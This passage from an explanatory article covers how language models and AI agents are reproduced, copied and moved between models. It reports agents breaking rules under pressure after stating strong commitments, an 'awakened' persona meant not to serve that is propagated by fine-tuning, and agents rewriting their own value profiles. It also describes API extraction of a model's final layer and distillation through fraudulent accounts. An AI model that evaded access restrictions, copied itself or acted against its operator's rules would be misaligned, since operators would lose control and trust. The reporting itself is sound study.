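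| MATH-500 | 89.0% | 93.5% | 91.6%, 92.8%, 94.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8% | 52.4% | 49.1%, 50.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.4% | 37.4% | 37.4%, 37.6% |

The scores in the last column all come from the same weights, so their spread gives a rough noise floor. On AIME 2024 they differ by 12 points, so the rebuilt model's lead of 1.4 points is weak evidence that it is better. DeepSeek's model is also the one whose AIME score varied so much between hardware settings in the tests by Yuan and colleagues. On MATH-500, the rebuilt model scored below all four of DeepSeek's results, so it is probably worse at those problems.

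Hugging Face measured a score of 50.8% on AIME, where DeepSeek reported 55.5%. Hugging Face suggests that its scores differ from DeepSeek's because the two companies averaged different numbers of answers per problem. That can't fully explain this gap, because DeepSeek's paper gives 64 answers per problem for AIME, the same number Hugging Face used. With that many answers, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of nearly 5 points. Prompts, software or answer-checking may also differ.

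### Why equal scores do not make a copy

The two models learned from different data with different settings:

| | DeepSeek's model | Rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adjusted for longer texts |
| Teacher for reasoning | An unfinished version of R1 | The finished R1 |
| Training examples | About 800,000 | 350,000 |
| Examples of other tasks | About a quarter | None |
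| Passes through the data | 2 to 3 | 5 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00008 | 0.00004 |

Hugging Face could not have used the same teacher, because DeepSeek did not release the unfinished version's weights. The rebuilt model was also trained on no examples of writing or translation. All four benchmarks test mathematics, science or programming, so they would not show whether the model does worse at other tasks. A student can also pick up its teacher's dispositions from ordinary answers, so a different teacher and different examples could change its behaviour in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. Detecting those changes would require comparing the two models' answers item by item.

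A rebuilt model can also be a poor reproduction because it outperforms the original. *OpenThoughts* describes a 7-billion-weight model trained on 1.2 million examples from a different teacher, QwQ-32B. It may well be more useful than DeepSeek's model, which it beat by 15.3 points on AIME 2025, 17.2 on LiveCodeBench and 20.5 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA figure implies that DeepSeek's model scored only 33.5%, far below the 49% to 52% in the table above, so much of the GPQA lead may come from how the test was run.

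Repeating the reinforcement learning would be harder. DeepSeek used about 146,000 prompts and 142,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero and R1, starting from a base model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Hugging Face expects to need large new datasets for this step.

### The same recipe with another seed

Even with the full recipe, a second training run would normally produce a different model, because the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured how much the seed matters using Pythia, a family of language models whose data and training settings are public. They trained models of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights) with nine new seeds each, for a total of 50 runs including the original at each size.

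Most overall results were stable across seeds. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and improved at about the same points in training. The experimenters could also read similar information about grammar and meaning from the models' activations.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million weights were exceptions. Their training error suddenly jumped, their accuracy dropped, and they finished well below the other eight. Someone who trained only one of these two models might have blamed the recipe.

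Individual answers varied much more than accuracy did. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the original run using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. After the early part of training, it settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options, all chosen equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that the models agree on 62.5% of questions and differ on 37.5%. Four-bit rounding usually changes far fewer answers, so a new run of the full recipe can be further from the original than a heavily compressed copy of its weights.

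That comparison is limited because these models are tiny. On the harder tests, none did better than guessing, and models that are unsure of their answers are the most likely to disagree, so larger models would probably agree more often. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-weight models trained with different seeds, but their intermediate versions are not public. Rebuilt models such as Hugging Face's should also vary less, because they start from the same trained weights rather than from random numbers.

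### Training twice to the same bits

Fixing the seed removes the largest source of variation but doesn't guarantee identical weights. For the weights to match, each sum has to run in the same order both times, as with inference. Training adds more sums, because at every step the software combines the weight changes calculated on many GPUs. A difference in the last digit at one step affects all later steps.

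A bit-identical second run would therefore need:

- the same starting weights, data and data order
- the same settings and software versions
- the same type and number of chips, with the work divided in the same way
- arithmetic routines that always add in the same order
- no undetected hardware errors.

Hugging Face meets much of this list for OpenR1-Distill-7B by publishing the dataset, seed, settings, software versions and number of GPUs. But it claims only to have reproduced a model's abilities, and does not report a second run that gave an identical file. The PolyPythias runs don't test whether repeating a run gives an identical file either, since each used a different seed. Nobody outside DeepSeek can try this for R1 without the missing data.

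If two training runs produced identical weights, comparing the hashes of their weight files would prove it. An outsider could then confirm that a published model came from the published data, which they couldn't do from benchmark scores.

### Fine-tunes shipped as adapters

Developers often publish a fine-tuned model without publishing its full weights. They freeze the base model's weights and train a small set of additional ones, known as an adapter. In the most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a weight matrix W becomes

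W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The publisher ships only B and A, and the user supplies W.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, each contains 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. An adapter for four such matrices in each of 32 layers has about 8.4 million numbers. At 16 bits per number, the adapter takes up 17 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights.

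An adapter records only a change, so the result depends on the weights the user adds it to. With another base, V, the result is

V + BA = (W + BA) + (V − W)

Adding an adapter trained on base model W to a different base V produces a model whose weights differ from the intended ones by exactly the difference between V and W. If V is a slightly updated version of W, this difference is small and the adapter may still work fairly well. If V comes from a training run with another seed, the difference is about as large as the weights themselves.

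An adapter may not work on a base model that behaves identically to the one it was trained on. If the second model is a copy of the first with its internal units shuffled, the adapter would change the wrong units. The reliable check is to record the hash of the original base model's files with the adapter, then confirm that the files in use match it before applying the adapter.

Even with the right base model, merging the adapter into a 16-bit file rounds each sum of a base weight and the adapter's change to it. Near 0.234, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.001 apart, so a change smaller than about 0.0005 can disappear.

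### Adapters trained on a quantised base

To save memory, developers often train an adapter on a four-bit version of the base. The base weights are then W + E, where E is the rounding error, and the model they train and test is

W + E + BA

If they later merge the adapter into the original 16-bit weights, they get W + BA without the rounding error, so nobody has tested this exact model.

If a base weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.2 and training adds 0.01, the trained weight is 0.21. Merging the same update into the 16-bit base gives 0.244. This differs from the trained weight by 0.034, more than three times the size of the update.

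The merged model isn't necessarily worse, because the 16-bit base is usually slightly better than the four-bit one. But the adapter may have learned to correct for some of the four-bit base's rounding error, and it would still apply that correction to the 16-bit base, which doesn't need it.

In Kaya's safety tests, which involved no adapters, the quantisation error E alone cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with adversarial prompts by about 10 points. A developer who tests an adapter on that four-bit base and then merges it into the 16-bit weights removes the same error, so compliance could rise by a similar amount.

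Developers can keep the model they tested by expanding the four-bit weights to 16 bits, without restoring the lost digits, and merging the adapter into the expanded weights. In the example, this gives 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21, as in training. The file is then as large as any 16-bit model. Rounding the merged weights to four bits again would turn 0.21 back into 0.2 and erase the update, much as rounding can undo unlearning.

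### Copying through an API

Someone who has neither the weights nor the recipe may still be able to query the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the aim of accuracy, where a copy performs as well as the original on some set of tasks, from that of fidelity, where it gives nearly the same output for every input. Hugging Face is aiming for accuracy with its rebuilt model.

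Carlini and colleagues aimed for fidelity, but in only one layer. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the layer's width. They describe the layer as a relatively small part of the model, without giving a percentage. For comparison, in the first generation of Llama models, which are open, a matrix of this kind holds about 1.9% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter model.

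Even that layer is not an exact copy, because the recovered numbers match the original's only after an unknown mathematical transformation. It also cannot produce text without the layers before it. OpenAI and Google made the attack harder by changing their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) still describes the 2024 result as recovering the final layer with the same limitation.

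Distillation through an API can cover far more of a model's behaviour, but it recovers none of its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to improve their own models without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three companies had responded publicly.

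If the count is right, the campaigns collected 20 times as many exchanges as there were examples in the training set for DeepSeek's small models, which is enough to matter. But the count doesn't show how many exchanges ended up in training data, which models were trained on them, how much those models improved or how similar they are to Claude. Measuring that similarity would require comparing the models' answers with Claude's, ideally alongside answers from a version of the same model trained without Claude's data, which only its developer could provide.

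A model can give answers similar to another model's without deliberate copying. DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not include such text on purpose. According to Just Security, however, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

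## Moving an agent to another model

A company that runs an agent may want to replace the agent's model when a better one comes out, or may have to when the provider retires the old one. The agent's system prompt, memory and tools are ordinary files, which the company can copy bit for bit and check with a hash. The company has to replace only the weights and the tokeniser, chat template and architecture settings that belong to them.

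The copied files affect behaviour only when a model reads them. A rule such as "Follow policy even when it is inconvenient" may lead one model to refuse an insistent manager and another to give way, because the two learned different responses to such sentences in training. Benchmarks such as RepliBench test whether an agent can do the tasks involved in copying itself, but not whether the copy would behave like the original.

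### Memory written by one model and read by another

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, separated the model that writes an agent's memory from the model that reads it. They used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model turned the same 48 invented histories into free-form notes and into records with a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday". Both models then answered 160 questions about each history. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from its training. The table shows the share of correct answers:

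| Memory | Llama reads it | Qwen reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's notes | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen's notes | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Llama's fixed-format records | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Qwen's fixed-format records | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Full transcript | 71.2% | 91.1% |

Goyal and Ray found that Qwen scores 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama scores 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own. An agent that moves from Llama to Qwen keeps Llama's notes, and its score falls by only 3.7 points, from 37.6% to 33.9%. The score of an agent that moves from Qwen to Llama hardly changes. Most of the 13.3-point and 9.9-point differences therefore come from the quality of the notes. In an earlier trial, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the facts needed to answer the questions and Llama's kept 64.5%, although Llama's notes were longer.

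When the records had a fixed format, it made almost no difference which model had written them, but Qwen's accuracy in answering questions was 14 points higher than Llama's. Goyal and Ray built the format from the same kinds of event as the invented histories, so the histories fit it unusually well. Real conversations would probably fit it less well.

A new model can't recover facts that the old one left out of its notes. When Goyal and Ray had the new model rewrite the inherited notes, it never reached 90% of the score it got with its own notes. When given the full history instead, Qwen reached 90% in 34 of 48 cases. Llama never did, because it always hit its output limit before finishing.

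Many agents search their memory using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model calculates so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Goyal and Ray replaced one embedding model with a newer version. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 54.5% when they recalculated every embedding, but only to 47.5% when they recalculated half. Both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so the database accepted the mixture without an error.

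### Replicating a persona

People who had grown attached to a character on GPT-4o often tried to move it to another model by copying its prompt, usually without much success. In 2026, a group of experimenters tested whether fine-tuning could do better. They chose an "awakened" persona from Reddit, whose system prompt tells the model that it exists to become something and not to serve. The experiment had four steps:

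- The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations, which made it favour the persona even without the prompt. This model was the original.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained fine-tuning to the original, which was playing the persona, and asked what a successor should keep. Sonnet then turned the conversation into a specification with ten topics, ten essential behaviours, sixteen vocabulary terms and eight things to avoid.
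- Sonnet wrote the user's side of 50 new conversations to this specification, and the original wrote the replies.
- The experimenters trained an unmodified GPT-4o on these 50 conversations, and later trained Llama-3.3-70B on the same ones.

This is distillation in which the teacher helps choose the training data. To see how it changed the weights, the experimenters removed the system prompt and had each model rate seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2. Each model's score was its rating of the persona minus its average rating of the other six descriptions. Unmodified GPT-4o scored −1.08, the original +0.88 and the GPT-4o successor +1.38. Llama's score rose only from +0.25 to +0.42.

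The experimenters concluded that the persona's own specification had worked better than their choice of training data. Four trials per model are weak evidence for this. The successor also learned from a teacher that already favoured the persona, while the original had not learned from such a teacher.

The second test was one of recognition. The original, with its persona prompt, wrote 50 probes, which included questions about identity, everyday requests and attempts to talk it out of the persona. For each probe, it saw its own answer and one from another model, in random order, and had to pick its own. If the answers are indistinguishable, it should be right about 50% of the time. The table shows how often it was right:

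| Other model | Without the persona prompt | With the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-4o | 100% | 22% |
| The original's own weights | 96% | 52% |
| GPT-4o successor | 98% | 58% |
| Llama successor | not reported | 52% |

The 58% and 52% are weak evidence of a faithful copy, though the experimenters read them as signs of one. Getting 29 of 50 choices correct (58%) is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 71%. If the original could recognise its own answers 65% of the time, a test with 50 probes would have only about an even chance of producing a significant result.

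The 22% is a bigger problem for the claim. Unmodified GPT-4o had none of the special training, yet the original mistook GPT-4o's answers for its own on 39 of 50 probes. A rate that far below chance means the judge detected a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A score near 50% could therefore hide real differences if the judge interprets them correctly on some probes and wrongly on others.

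The experimenters also changed the judge's instructions during the experiment. They first asked which answer felt as if it came from an entity with the same identity, and the judge preferred the Llama successor's answers to the original's 74% of the time. They concluded that the judge favoured exaggerated versions of the persona, so they warned it against caricature and asked for accurate identification. The Llama result then moved to chance. The warning may well have been sensible, but the first result shows that the two sets of answers differed.

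Without the prompt, the original could tell its answers from the successor's 98% of the time, so the prompt accounts for most of the resemblance. The recognition test did not include an untrained Llama with the prompt, so whether training added to Llama's resemblance is unknown. The results come from a forum post and cover one persona. They show that a model with a capable helper can produce training data that shift another model's stated preferences towards a persona, but not that the successor would make the same decisions as the original.

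### When a difference counts as drift

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested decisions. They treat an agent as a combination of a model, a set of files that its operator controls, and a way of presenting tasks. To test a move, they change only the model. Two runs of an unchanged agent also differ, so they run each agent twice and count a difference between models as drift only if

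|new model's rate − old model's rate| > |old model's second run − old model's first run|

and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the models excludes zero.

They applied this to 96 workplace scenarios from twelve regulated fields. The agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose an option in the scenario, and finally faced a challenge to its choice. Its files described an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable and contained three invented memories of resisting pressure. Three open models ran every scenario five times in each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs. Another model judged whether the final choice complied with the rules:

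| Model | Complied without the files | Complied with the files | Difference between two runs with the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 91.2% | 97.1% | 0.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% | 0.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% | 0.5 points |

The same files raised Gemma's compliance rate from the lowest of the three models to the highest, but did not significantly change GLM's or DeepSeek's. Moving the agent between Gemma and GLM changed compliance by 3.3 points (interval 0.7 to 6.2), and between Gemma and DeepSeek by 2.5 points (0.1 to 5.3). Both changes count as drift. The change between GLM and DeepSeek was 0.7 points, slightly more than the difference between reruns, but its interval includes zero.

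The result for Gemma and DeepSeek is borderline, particularly because Kang and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. The result for GLM and DeepSeek is weaker evidence that the two models behave alike than it looks, because the test compares only overall rates. GLM broke the rules in 6.2% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. If they did so in entirely different runs, nearly 12% of their decisions would differ, even though their overall rates are only 0.7 percentage points apart.

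Asking the agents about their principles would not have shown which of them would break the rules. In every run, the judge rated the agent's initial commitment to the rules as strong or absolute, including in the runs where the agent then broke them. Kang and colleagues also added a note to the files saying that the model had changed but the agent's values had not. The note had no significant effect on any model.

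All three models received the same short, generic files. An agent that has worked with one model for months would have memories shaped by that model, and moving it might cause more drift or less.

### Lifecycle rules and an identity benchmark

In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) use records and authority, rather than behaviour, to define whether an agent is still the same agent. In their design, RIPA, an agent consists of its identity file, its memory and its "body" (its code, prompts, tools and policies). The model, harness, server and chat accounts are replaceable. Migration replaces some of these replaceable parts and leaves a single agent. Replication starts the same saved state more than once, and a fork creates a new agent under separate control.

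A migration is valid under RIPA if it meets six conditions:

- The identity file and the record of its history stay the same.
- The memory continues from its earlier state.
- The body stays at the same version.
- Only one running copy has the authority to act as the agent.
- Any gain or loss of abilities is visible.
- Names from the new environment, such as that of a chat account, don't replace the agent's own.

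To enforce the fourth condition, the software first stops the old copy and saves its state. It then checks the saved files against their hashes, loads them in the new environment, and increases a counter before the new copy starts work. Programs that follow the rules reject any request with an old counter value. A copy that has its own passwords and ignores the counter could still act, so the operator would also have to revoke its access.

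Zhao and Zhao moved one working agent between a laptop and a desktop, from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and from Slack to Telegram. The moves preserved its identity and memory hashes and the identifiers of 22 past tasks. In a more controlled test, five agents each went from Codex to a system called Muse and back while working on a short sum, and all five finished at the first attempt. A person supervised these moves. In another case, the experimenters killed a process halfway through, and the agent recovered and completed its task once. Zhao and Zhao do not claim that any of the agents behaved the same after the move.

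The same two researchers also built PAI-Bench, a benchmark for behaviour, which they describe in *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026). They gave sixteen invented identities to three versions of GPT-5.6, making 48 agents, and tested each agent with 32 probes. Every agent could name its "direct parent", the identity that came before it, when asked directly, but only one of the 48 mentioned its parent when asked to describe who it was and where it came from. In a follow-up with eight agents, the researchers asked for three details by name: the agent's own name, its parent and its form of address for its collaborator. The number of agents that gave all three rose from none to seven.

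A probe can therefore make an agent's identity look lost when the agent has only left part of it out. Scores also depend on the judge model. When two judge models scored the same 768 answers, they gave the same grade to only 48% of them, and one judge's average was 12.5 points lower than the other's.

RIPA's tests moved real agents but hardly measured their behaviour. PAI-Bench measured behaviour in detail, but only in fresh installations that were never moved. Nobody has yet run PAI-Bench's probes before and after an actual migration. An agent could meet all six of RIPA's conditions and still show drift by the standard of Kang and colleagues, because RIPA's conditions determine which copy may act, while that standard tests how the copy acts.

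### Profiles that agents edit themselves

An agent's files can also change while it stays on the same model. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where they had to find water to survive. Each agent had a profile listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, kept as a fixed original and an editable copy. The agent scored new memories for importance. When the total reached a set threshold, it saw both versions of the profile and decided whether to revise the editable one.

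In nine pilot runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In a separate study of the threshold, five of 25 agents revised their profiles at the lowest setting, two at the middle one and one at the highest. Agents with ruthless profiles gained a net two rules that protect others at each of the two lower settings and none at the highest.

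Only eight of the 75 profiles in the second study were revised, too few to show much about the direction in which profiles drift. The agents may have added moral rules because of the model's safety training, or because seeing two versions of a profile suggested that it should change. Many agents died before they could revise anything. Ng and colleagues compared only the text of the profiles, so nobody knows whether the new rules affected what the agents did.

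Moving an agent is still more complicated if it edits its own profile. If the agent has rewritten its profile since its owner last approved it, copying the profile exactly carries over text that nobody has reviewed. If it rewrites the profile again after the move, later changes in behaviour could come from the new text or from the new model.

### Checking a move

The operator can start by listing every file and setting the agent depends on, with a version and a hash for each, including the system prompt, approved profile, memory, tool definitions, harness, sampling settings, embedding model, and the exact model and provider. Keeping the approved profile separate from the editable one, as in the desert simulation, makes any edits by the agent easy to see. If the hashes still match after the move, changes to the files did not cause any new behaviour. The operator should also keep the full history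 where privacy rules allow, in case the notes are incomplete.

The next step is to give the old agent a fixed set of probes, say 200, twice and the new agent the same set once, always starting from the same saved memory. If the old agent's two runs differ on 6 decisions and the new agent's run differs from the first of them on 25, the new model has probably changed the agent's behaviour. If the new agent's run differs on 7, there is no clear sign of drift.

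The probes should require decisions or tool calls rather than just ask whether the agent will follow the rules, since every agent in the compliance tests promised to do so. They should include close decisions, which are the most likely to change. The operator should use the same judge throughout. A failed tool call may come from the new provider's template or parser, as happened with Kimi K2, so the operator should check the software before blaming the model.

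Unrealistic tests can produce false alarms. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) at first found that an agent's answers to different probes became more alike as its context filled up, but the filler was one bureaucratic text repeated many times. With varied filler, the effect did not appear in contexts of up to 150,000 tokens.

Finally, someone with the authority to do so should approve one successor by name and version. The operator has to stop the old copy before starting the new one, and should revoke the old copy's passwords and access keys. The new copy should get only the permissions the old one had, even if the new server could offer more. If the probes reveal unacceptable drift, the operator can shut down the successor and restart the old agent from its saved state, provided the old model is still available.
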